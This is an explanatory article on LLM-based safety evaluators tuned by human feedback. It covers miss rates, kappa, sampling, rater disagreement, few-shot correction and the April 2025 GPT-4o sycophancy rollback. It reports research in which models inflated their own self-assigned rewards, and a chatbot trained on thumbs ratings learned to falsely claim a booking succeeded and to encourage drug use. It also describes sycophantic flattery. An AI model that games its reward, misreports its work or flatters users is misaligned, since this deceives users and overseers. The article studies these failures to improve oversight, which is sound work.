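# Automated safety evaluators tuned by feedback: agreement with people, drift and self-grading

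## How a safety evaluator works and where feedback enters

A safety evaluator is a language model that grades a language model's outputs against written safety criteria. Chatbot developers use evaluators to estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, to monitor for such advice after release, and to train the next version to avoid it. Researchers also call the evaluator a judge, grader or autograder, and the method LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM is a large language model). The model that writes the outputs, called the generator, may be unrelated to the evaluator, closely related to it, or the same model. People write or approve the criteria, check some of the verdicts and correct those they think are wrong. Tuning by feedback means using these corrections to change the evaluator.

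Developers turned to automated evaluators because human grading is too expensive and too slow to keep up with the volume. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and the raters were picking the better of two general-purpose answers, which is a different task from deciding whether an answer could hurt someone. The volume has also grown since then. OpenAI describes hundreds of millions of safe interactions with ChatGPT every day and much rarer risky ones, so anyone looking for the risky ones by hand would mostly read harmless text. In medicine the graders are physicians, whose time is expensive and whose ratings vary, as *AI Consilium*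 (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions from language models, points out. It still uses physicians as the primary reference, arguing that the evidence does not support an unconditional switch to model judges.

### A reply, a verdict and a correction

In an invented case, a user tells a chatbot that their chest has felt tight for an hour and the ache runs into their left arm, and asks whether an antacid is worth trying. The generator answers that this sounds like heartburn, recommends the antacid, and adds that the user should see a doctor if the feeling lasts more than a few days.

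The developer's rubric, the written criteria that the evaluator applies, requires a reply to avoid harmful advice, carry suitable warnings and recommend a health professional where appropriate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a study of medical question answering that used much the same criteria. The evaluator receives the conversation and the rubric in its prompt and returns the verdict "safe". An antacid is harmless in itself, and the reply does mention a doctor.

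A physician reviewing a sample of verdicts marks this one wrong because the symptoms call for immediate emergency care, so a referral in a few days' time is dangerous. The physician's label, preferably with a written reason, is the feedback. The developer can use it to rewrite the rubric so that a referral counts only if its urgency fits the symptoms. The developer can also add the corrected case to the evaluator's prompt as a few-shot example, a graded case that shows how to judge. Once there are many such corrections, the developer can train the evaluator on them.

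The physician's label can also be disputed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when they rated ChatGPT's replies to users in mental distress as desirable or undesirable. Tuning an evaluator to one clinician's corrections may therefore make it agree less with another clinician.

### Three forms of grading

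*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three ways an evaluator can judge outputs. In direct assessment, the evaluator reads one output and scores it, say 4 out of 5 for safety. In pairwise comparison, it reads two outputs and picks the better one. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no on each of several specific criteria, and a program adds up the answers.

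A single score for the chest-pain reply can hide its fatal flaw, because a polite tone and a sensible warning can raise the score. A comparison would probably favour a reply that sends the user to an emergency department. But a comparison between two bad replies still produces a winner, so a developer who needs to know whether a reply is safe enough to send also needs another check. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but they expected single scores to fluctuate more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

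Yes/no items leave the least room for vagueness. HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark that Pombal and colleagues used, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct rubric items. Each item has a weight that the evaluator does not see, and a generator loses points for meeting items with negative weights. For the chest-pain reply, a positive item could be "Tells the user to seek emergency care now", and a negative item could be "Offers a firm diagnosis without enough information".

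More detailed questions do not guarantee better verdicts, though. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an overall score, an analytical rubric and a checklist on medical chatbot replies, with three models as judges. The task was to spot replies that clinicians considered incomplete. The judges' areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Completeness is only one part of safety, but a safety judge has to notice omissions such as a missing instruction to call an ambulance.

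### Where the verdicts go

A developer can put verdicts to three uses, and a wrong verdict does different damage in each.

The simplest use is a benchmark, in which the evaluator grades the generator's replies to a fixed set of test prompts. The score is the share of replies that pass, so grading errors distort the published number. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes running "LLM-based grading models" over replies to such prompts, with a metric called not_unsafe that records whether the reply avoided what OpenAI's policy forbids.

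Production monitoring applies the same kind of judgement to real traffic. A miss leaves a dangerous reply undiscovered, and a false alarm wastes somebody's time. Monitoring is hard because the cases it looks for are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

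In training, the verdict becomes a reward, a number the generator learns to increase. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes an OpenAI method, penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity under a written safety specification and rewards helpfulness in the rest. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns rubric items directly into rewards for medical and scientific answers. Evaluator errors are most dangerous in training because the generator adapts to them. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies one such error in medical tasks, "vacuous credit", in which judges give high marks on a criterion even though the response lacks the information or action it requires. An evaluator that credited the late referral in the chest-pain reply could similarly train a chatbot to end every answer with a perfunctory line about seeing a doctor.

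OpenAI's work on mental distress shows how widely measurements of one behaviour can vary. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, automated evaluations scored the updated GPT-5 at 92% compliant, against 27% for the previous version. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated 65% fewer non-compliant replies. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies, but they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. Because these measurements used different conversations and baselines, they cannot be used to verify one another, and the 92% is not a rate of safe behaviour in ordinary use.

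### Two loops, and what happens when they close on each other

Human feedback and evaluator scores are used in separate loops. In the evaluator-tuning loop, people correct verdicts and the developer changes the evaluator. This does not change the generator, so after the physician's correction, the chatbot would still tell the next user to take an antacid. In the model-improvement loop, the evaluator scores the generator's outputs, and the developer uses the scores to select, change or train the generator. The evaluator, including its errors, does not change in this loop.

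The feedback loops for the evaluator and the chatbot both affect the evaluator's verdicts, so a change in either can alter the reported share of unsafe replies. Suppose a developer retunes the evaluator and retrains the chatbot in the same month, and that share falls from 5% to 3%. The chatbot may be safer, or the evaluator may be more lenient, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone. Even if nobody means to change the evaluator, its agreement with people's judgements can drift as models and standards change.

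Feedback becomes circular when one model family writes the outputs, grades them and learns from the grades. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) see a conflict of interest when a model, or one closely related to it, evaluates safety-filtered versions of that model. Evaluators often grade their own outputs more favourably than equally good outputs from other models, a bias called self-preference. A related problem, preference leakage, inflates the scores of a generator trained on data from a model related to the evaluator. Pombal and colleagues warn that such a bias can reinforce itself during self-improvement, so that models earn higher grades from themselves without getting better at the task.

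Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the most direct form of self-grading. (Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of earning it.) They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on sentiment classification, simple arithmetic and one-sentence news summaries. In the self-grading condition, the model wrote an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, and that grade was its reward. A model could therefore always get a reward of 1 by giving itself a 1, while an honest grade for imperfect work would earn less. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure and the model did not grade itself, accuracy reached about 0.20.

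To separate the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence, a comparison condition had the model grade itself but earn no reward for the grade. Its grades for summaries still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, against about 0.92 in the circular condition, so much of the inflation occurred without any incentive and the incentive added the rest. Inflation was much smaller on sentiment, about 0.20, where right answers are clearer. Medical safety looks more like summarisation because its right answers are less clear, though this is an extrapolation from two small models on three easy tasks. The circularity is also weaker when a developer uses a frozen copy of the model as evaluator, since the generator can then raise its grade only through what it writes.

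Adding more models to check the evaluator does not by itself provide an outside reference. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that chains of model judges can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement, and they want comparison with human or task-grounded criteria. Corrections from people are one such outside reference, provided the developer properly measures the evaluator's agreement with them.

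### Miss rate, false alarm rate and kappa

Suppose people read 1,000 of the chatbot's replies to medical questions and mark 50 of them unsafe. The miss rate is the share of those 50 that the evaluator passes as safe. The false alarm rate is the share of the other 950 that it flags as unsafe. Many papers instead report sensitivity, also called recall (1 minus the miss rate), and specificity (1 minus the false alarm rate).

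Suppose people judge 50 of 1,000 replies unsafe. An evaluator that passes every reply agrees with them on 950, or 95%, but catches none of the unsafe ones. An evaluator that catches 30 of the 50 and raises 20 false alarms agrees on 960, or 96%. Their agreement rates differ by only one percentage point, although the first evaluator is useless and the second catches most of the unsafe replies. The second still misses 40% of them.

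Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives it for safe/unsafe verdicts as

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

where pₐ is the observed agreement and p and q are the shares of replies that each rater calls unsafe. For the evaluator that passes everything, p = 0.05 and q = 0, so chance agreement is 0.95, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is 0. For the evaluator that catches 30, both shares are 0.05. Chance agreement is 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905, and kappa is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement.

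The table adds a more suspicious evaluator, which catches 45 of the 50 at the price of 100 false alarms.

| Evaluator | Unsafe replies caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 30 | 20 | 96% | 0.58 | 40% | 2.1% |
| Suspicious | 45 | 100 | 89.5% | 0.42 | 10% | 10.5% |

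The moderate evaluator scores higher on both agreement and kappa, but it lets through four times as many dangerous replies as the suspicious one. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe the same conflict between two real judges at Meta, on 1,000 samples with 83 violations. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, and the one with 85% missed 20. They recommend averaging sensitivity and specificity, which favours the Meta judge with fewer misses and, in our example, the suspicious evaluator (0.90 against 0.79). That average weights a percentage point of miss rate the same as a percentage point of false alarm rate, which may not suit a developer who has to pay physicians to read every flagged reply.

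Researchers disagree about whether kappa is suitable when unsafe outputs are rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which graded replies to users showing psychosis, chose kappa because it handles unbalanced labels well. Collot and colleagues object that it can fall towards zero as one label becomes rare. The arithmetic supports their objection. If the moderate evaluator's miss and false alarm rates stay the same but unsafe replies fall from 50 to 10 in 1,000, kappa drops from 0.58 to about 0.32. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason. For a safety evaluator, the miss rate and false alarm rate should be reported with both.

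A medical study, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), shows why. GPT-5.4-nano judged whether clinical answers were unsafely overconfident, meaning they gave a firm diagnosis or treatment on insufficient evidence, much like the heartburn reply. A prompt that made models weigh the evidence first cut the share of unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano graded them, and by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. The two judges agreed on 67% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.19. Almost all the disagreements were in one direction, which neither figure shows: GPT-5.4-nano alone rated 1,147 answers unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 5 alone rated 15 unsafe.

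Three physicians, who saw neither judge's verdicts, then rated a sample chosen to contain more unsafe answers. Compared with the physicians' majority rating, GPT-5.4-nano had a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 45%. These error rates suit a first screen followed by human review, but make the judge a poor tool for estimating how often a model is unsafe. The miss rate is based on only six unsafe answers, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 39%.

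## Collecting human feedback: thumbs ratings, corrections and expert labels

In the chest-pain case, the user might well give the chatbot's answer a thumbs-up because it was quick, friendly and reassuring. The physician who later checks the evaluator's verdict of "safe" would give that verdict a thumbs-down. These ratings don't contradict each other, because the user is rating satisfaction with the reply while the physician is rating whether the evaluator graded it correctly. A developer who pools them as "human feedback" may tune the evaluator to approve reassuring answers.

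Besides giving a thumbs rating, reviewers can correct a wrong verdict and explain the correction, or they can label the reply without seeing the verdict, as the three physicians in Afrasyab's study did.

| Feedback | What it measures | Who gives it | Cost | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's thumb on a reply | Satisfaction with the reply | Any user who chooses to rate | Almost nothing | Few users rate; users often reward agreement and mark down correct refusals |
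| Reviewer's thumb on a verdict | Whether the reviewer accepts the grade | Staff or contractors | One reading of the conversation | The verdict sways the reviewer; reviewers often see only flagged replies |
| Corrected verdict with a reason | The right grade and the rule behind it | A reviewer who knows the subject | One reading, plus time to write | The verdict sways the reviewer; corrections cover only the errors somebody noticed |
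| Expert label made without the verdict | The expert's own judgement of the reply | For medical replies, a clinician | One reading at an expert's hourly rate | Experts disagree; samples stay small |

A thumbs-down on the verdict "safe" implies that the right answer was "unsafe", but on a score of 4 out of 5 it implies only that the score was wrong. A thumbs-up can also mislead, since an evaluator might flag the chest-pain reply because of the antacid and overlook the late referral. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar problem with preference labels, which record the response a person prefers but not the reason, so a model trained on them can copy undesirable tendencies without anyone seeing what causes them. A written reason such as "these symptoms need an ambulance now" records what ratings and preference labels leave out, and it lets another reviewer check whether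 the correction was right.

### What users reward

An evaluator trained on user reactions can predict user satisfaction well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to predict whether a chatbot message would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to it. They used the model to score ten successive chatbot versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rates of Love reactions they later received from real users.

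The model was much less suitable as a judge of safety. It sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped. The model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. The reactions were not a representative sample of conversations either, since only about 0.1% of messages received one, and those were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

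Han and colleagues then used the predicted reactions as one of several rewards when training the chatbot. The version that weighted them most heavily drew 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, apparently because users often leave a heart on a closing message. The developers kept a separate safety reward throughout, and the losses would presumably have been larger without it.

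Written reactions have similar faults. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to answers in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of 10,000 replies, 17% expressed dissatisfaction, 1% expressed praise and 82% contained no explicit opinion. Some of the complaints were about correct refusals. The language model found and fixed about 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of 186,000, or roughly 0.3%.

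Those few labels had a large effect on a reward model trained on the data. When a sensitive request called for a refusal, the model preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the fixes and 90.4% with them. But on ordinary requests, where the helpful answer was the right one, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. So part of the gain looks like a general shift towards refusals, which in a safety evaluator would mean fewer misses and more false alarms.

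Most user complaints have little to do with refusals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found refusals in fewer than 3% of the replies they sampled, and the share hardly differed between praised, criticized and randomly chosen replies. They also found that users praised models for answering improper requests, sometimes to encourage a model to keep breaking its safety rules. User feedback can therefore be sensible overall but wrong in the small part of the traffic that a safety evaluator is meant to judge.

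### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving thumbs ratings was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

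OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the thumbs signal "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

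The company called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report a training run that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare their reactions. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs ratings, so OpenAI used the same kind of feedback in training the update and in approving it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later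 described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. It then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. The announced changes did not include removing thumbs ratings from training.

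OpenAI used this signal to train the generator and did not describe tuning an evaluator with it, so any lesson for evaluator tuning is an inference. That inference is fairly safe, because the model that Han and colleagues trained on Love reactions did grade replies, and it learned to give valid refusals lower scores.

Sycophancy can also arise before a model is trained on preference feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model. On open-ended questions, the share of replies that validated the user rose from 18.9% to 80.9% during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then lowered it slightly, to 75.6%. This result comes from one small model and does not establish what happened to GPT-4o. Still, a developer who removes thumbs data could end up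 with a sycophantic generator, or with a sycophantic evaluator built from the same base.

### Simulated users and real ones

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on thumbs ratings that reward bad behaviour (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, and other language models played the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards replies with a thumbs-up and away from replies with a thumbs-down.

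In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. When only 2% of the simulated users gave such feedback, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave properly with the rest.

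Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour in two ways. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests, which made the problem harder to see. They also used GPT-4o-mini, in effect, as a safety evaluator to remove harmful conversations before training, and this often helped. In the booking case, however, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip, a kind of manipulation the filter was less likely to catch.

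All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training can lead to when some feedback rewards harm, but they don't measure how common such feedback is.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify over 500,000 Claude conversations, all rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down by users, by their risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret. Users apparently give lower ratings once they notice harm,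 so the ratings are little help when the harm is a false belief the user still holds.

These ratings cover whole conversations and do not show how the same users would have rated a better reply. The raters also chose to rate, so they may differ from other users. The bias in raw thumbs ratings does not always carry over fully to preference models. When the researchers used one of Claude's standard preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to 360 difficult synthetic prompts, the share of risky replies did not change substantially.

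### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Using trained reviewers instead of users avoids confusing satisfaction with correctness, but a reviewer who sees the evaluator's verdict may go along with it. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people read each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

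The crowdworkers' majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's tags when the workers had not seen those tags, and 81–87% when they had. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not lower the match below 81%. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, of 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

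GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66–79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference. People also felt more confident with the suggestions. Reviewers are usually shown the verdict because checking it is expected to be faster than judging from scratch.

Tagging themes is a loosely defined task, and the workers had no special training. Schroeder and colleagues think that experts might resist the suggestions better, and a precise safety rubric might also help. Still, each verdict that a reviewer accepts too easily counts as agreement, so the error always makes the evaluator look better.

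*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which covers a different labelling task, describes a simple remedy: annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's, and an expert later reviews the disagreements. Annotators still benefit from a second opinion, since the model's judgements sometimes included things they had overlooked. For a safety evaluator, the clinician would label the chest-pain reply first. The software would show the evaluator's verdict only if it differed from the label, and the clinician would then give a reason. The clinician therefore reads the reply once and provides an independent label and, where the two disagree, a correction. The developer should keep the original label even if the clinician changes it after seeing the verdict, and should use only the original to measure agreement.

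### Choosing which outputs to label

Reviewers often see only the replies the evaluator has flagged, because those need action. Their corrections can then reveal false alarms but not misses. The physician would not see the chest-pain reply, for example, because the evaluator passed it.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check software that searches patient records for a rare outcome. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, note that researchers often review every record the software has flagged but few or none of the others. Their solution is to review all the flagged records and a simple random sample of the rest, and then to weight the sample by how much it stands for. Applied to a safety evaluator, the plan would look like this:

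1. Run the evaluator over all replies from a fixed period and keep the full list, including the passed ones.
2. Send every flagged reply to the reviewers, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Add a random sample of the passed replies, and record each reply's chance of selection.
4. Shuffle the replies together and hide the verdicts.
5. Keep hand-picked cases, such as user complaints and replies to deliberately hostile prompts, in a separate set. They are useful for tuning but cannot show how often the evaluator errs.

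If reviewers find c unsafe replies among m sampled from the N that the evaluator passed, the estimated number of misses is c × N/m. With a unsafe replies among those it flagged, the estimated miss rate is

miss rate = (c × N/m) / (a + c × N/m).

The moderate evaluator from the earlier example flagged 50 of 1,000 replies, 30 of them correctly, and passed 950, of which 20 were unsafe. Suppose reviewers read all 50 flagged replies and a random 190 of the 950 passed ones, and find 4 unsafe replies among the 190. Each of the 190 represents five passed replies, so the reviewers estimate 20 misses among 50 unsafe replies, which gives the correct miss rate of 40%. If they forgot this weighting, they would count 4 misses among 34 unsafe replies and report 12%. They would find no misses at all if they read only the flagged replies.

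The estimate is still rough. Tang and colleagues' formula for its uncertainty gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 61% for the miss rate. Even if none of the 190 passed replies had been unsafe, the other 760 could have included a dozen unsafe ones.

Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the replies where misses are likely. Suppose 150 of the 950 passed replies are about symptoms or medicines, and 16 of the 20 misses are among them. Reviewers who read 100 of those 150 and 90 of the other 800 would expect to find about 11 unsafe replies instead of 4, with the same amount of reading. The developer must then multiply the misses found in the first group by 150/100 and those in the second by 800/90. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, sampling by risk reduced the error when the misses were concentrated in certain groups, and made little difference when the risk signal was weak. *Operationalizing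 content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses this method, called stratified sampling, to estimate how much a comment filter has missed.

Some such method is unavoidable in production traffic, because *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) shows mathematically that plain random sampling becomes impractical for estimating recall when one class is very rare. In the Claude study, about 0.076% of ordinary conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, so a developer who wanted 50 of them would have to read roughly 66,000 conversations chosen at random. Topic can help narrow the search, since moderate or severe risks appeared in about 5% of conversations on health and wellness and in fewer than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also used a small model to screen out irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of the relevant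 ones. A developer who sampled only from the conversations such a screen keeps would never see the relevant ones it discards, so the discarded conversations need a random sample too.

Commercial tools come with more modest advice. LangChain's *Improving LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback*, a guide from a company that makes software for building on language models, recommends having experts label outputs in a queue and then comparing their labels with the evaluator's. It suggests starting with at least 20 examples, representative of production and balanced between the two labels. For a safety evaluator these aims conflict, because production traffic contains hardly any unsafe replies. A balanced set is better for tuning. Twenty examples may expose a badly worded rubric, but only ten of them would be unsafe replies, so a single miss changes the miss rate by ten percentage points.

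### Recording disagreement between raters

Tang and colleagues assume that whoever reviews a record finds the true answer. Safety reviewers often disagree about that answer, as the clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies did. Some disagreements come from mistakes, and others from different views of what counts as harm.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) has the most extensive data on the question, with over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations from large and varied groups of raters. The ratings cover five areas: harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. The paper treats differences between raters as information about diversity of opinion, whereas many datasets would average them away. It also concedes that better ways are needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise, which can come from careless rating, a badly designed task or a confusing conversation.

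Having reviewers label the same reply again a month later can help separate errors from real disagreements. If a reviewer's label changes, the cause may be carelessness, although people's standards also shift as they grade. Written reasons help more. If one physician writes that chest tightness with arm pain needs an ambulance and another has overlooked the arm pain, the disagreement comes from an error that they can quickly resolve. If both have read everything and differ on whether a mild symptom justifies sending someone to hospital, the rubric probably doesn't cover the question, and whoever owns the rubric has to decide it.

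For this to work, the developer has to store every individual label, not just the majority label. Each label should come with the rater's identity code and expertise, the reason for the label, the rubric version, and whether the rater had seen the evaluator's verdict. An "unsure" option lets reviewers avoid guessing. If raters' backgrounds could affect their judgement, the developer can also record their age group, gender or ethnicity, with their consent. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for such information and uses DICES as an example.

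How a developer combines expert labels can change the evaluator's measured performance more than tuning does. Suppose three physicians label 100 replies. All three call 6 replies unsafe, exactly two call another 4 unsafe, and only one calls a further 10 unsafe. The evaluator flags all 6 of the unanimous cases, 3 of the 4 with two votes and 2 of the 10 with one. If "unsafe" requires a unanimous vote, its miss rate is zero. If a majority is enough, it misses 1 of 10, or 10%. If one vote is enough, it misses 9 of 20, or 45%. A developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the evaluator's results and report it next to the miss rate. A single vote may deserve more weight where a mistake could kill someone, though physicians would then have more replies to read.

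## Tuning the evaluator and what it gains

Once physicians have labelled some replies, the developer can use the labels to add few-shot examples, rewrite the rubric or fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights. The developer can also fit a formula that converts the evaluator's scores into the scores people would have given. With any of these methods, the developer has to keep some labels as a held-out set, because an evaluator can learn to reproduce its tuning labels without getting better on new replies.

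### Corrected verdicts as few-shot examples

The few-shot example for the chest-pain case contains the user's message, the chatbot's reply, the corrected verdict and the physician's reason. The next time the evaluator reads a reply that postpones urgent care, it can compare that reply with the graded case. A handful of corrections is enough to start, and the method works with any model, including those a developer can reach only through a paid interface.

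LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring language-model applications, has automated this since June 2024. As Chase (2024) describes in *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences*, a reviewer who disagrees with a verdict corrects it in the app and can add an explanation. The software stores the correction and inserts it into the evaluator's prompt on later runs. Chase called these evaluators "self-improving" but published no measurement of the improvement.

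According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, the software inserts five examples into the evaluator's prompt by default and picks them at random if it has stored more. With 100 stored corrections, the chest-pain case has a 5% chance of being among the five. The evaluator might then grade a reply about chest pain using five examples about diets and sleeping pills, and its verdict could depend on which examples were picked.

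Retrieval by similarity is meant to solve this. The software turns each stored case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the cases closest to the new reply. But cases can be similar in topic and differ in what makes them dangerous. The nearest neighbours of the chest-pain reply could be harmless conversations about heartburn, and their "safe" labels would pull the evaluator towards the wrong verdict.

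The gains from fixed examples can be very small. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, added one example per label to the prompts of three models on 29 grading tasks. Average agreement with people rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama-3 70B. Changes on individual tasks were sometimes much larger. Claude's agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 36%, while Mixtral's agreement on whether summaries were consistent with their source fell from 69% to 12%. On a medical task, where the models had to match a nurse's labels for types of response, agreement was 6% to 11% without examples and 9% to 12% with them.

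This was a weak form of the method, tested on models from 2023 and 2024. The examples were cases on which people agreed, whereas a reviewer's corrections tend to be cases the evaluator gets wrong. But the swings show that a developer can't assume adding examples helps. Examples also make every verdict more expensive. If each one is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), five add 4,000 tokens to the evaluator's input for every reply it grades.

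### A judge calibrated on 36 replies

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used a more careful version of few-shot correction. They tested whether a chatbot told to be sarcastic or cold stays that way over 100 turns of conversation. This required grading 90,000 replies on 7-point scales for harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathic language and human-likeness.

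Their calibration set had only 36 replies, one for each combination of three styles (default, sarcastic and cold), four domains (entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine) and three stages of the conversation. Five people rated all 36 and wrote a short reason for each rating. For every new reply, the software retrieved three of the 36 as references, matching them on style, domain and stage. The evaluator, DeepSeek-V3, received all five ratings and reasons for each reference instead of an average, so the prompt included the raters' disagreements. It also received the user's last message and the reply, but not the earlier conversation or the instruction that set the style.

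Reani and colleagues compared the evaluator's scores with the mean of five human ratings on a held-out set. In the table, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The other columns compare the evaluator's scores with the mean human rating.

| Scale | Alpha among raters | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation | Average error (points) |
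|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Negative emotion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| Inappropriate communication | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Empathic language | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.4 |
| Human-likeness | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 2.0 |

These correlations are high except for human-likeness, on which the raters disagreed with each other. They don't show how much the calibration helped, because the paper doesn't report results for the same evaluator without the references. It also doesn't report the size of the held-out set.

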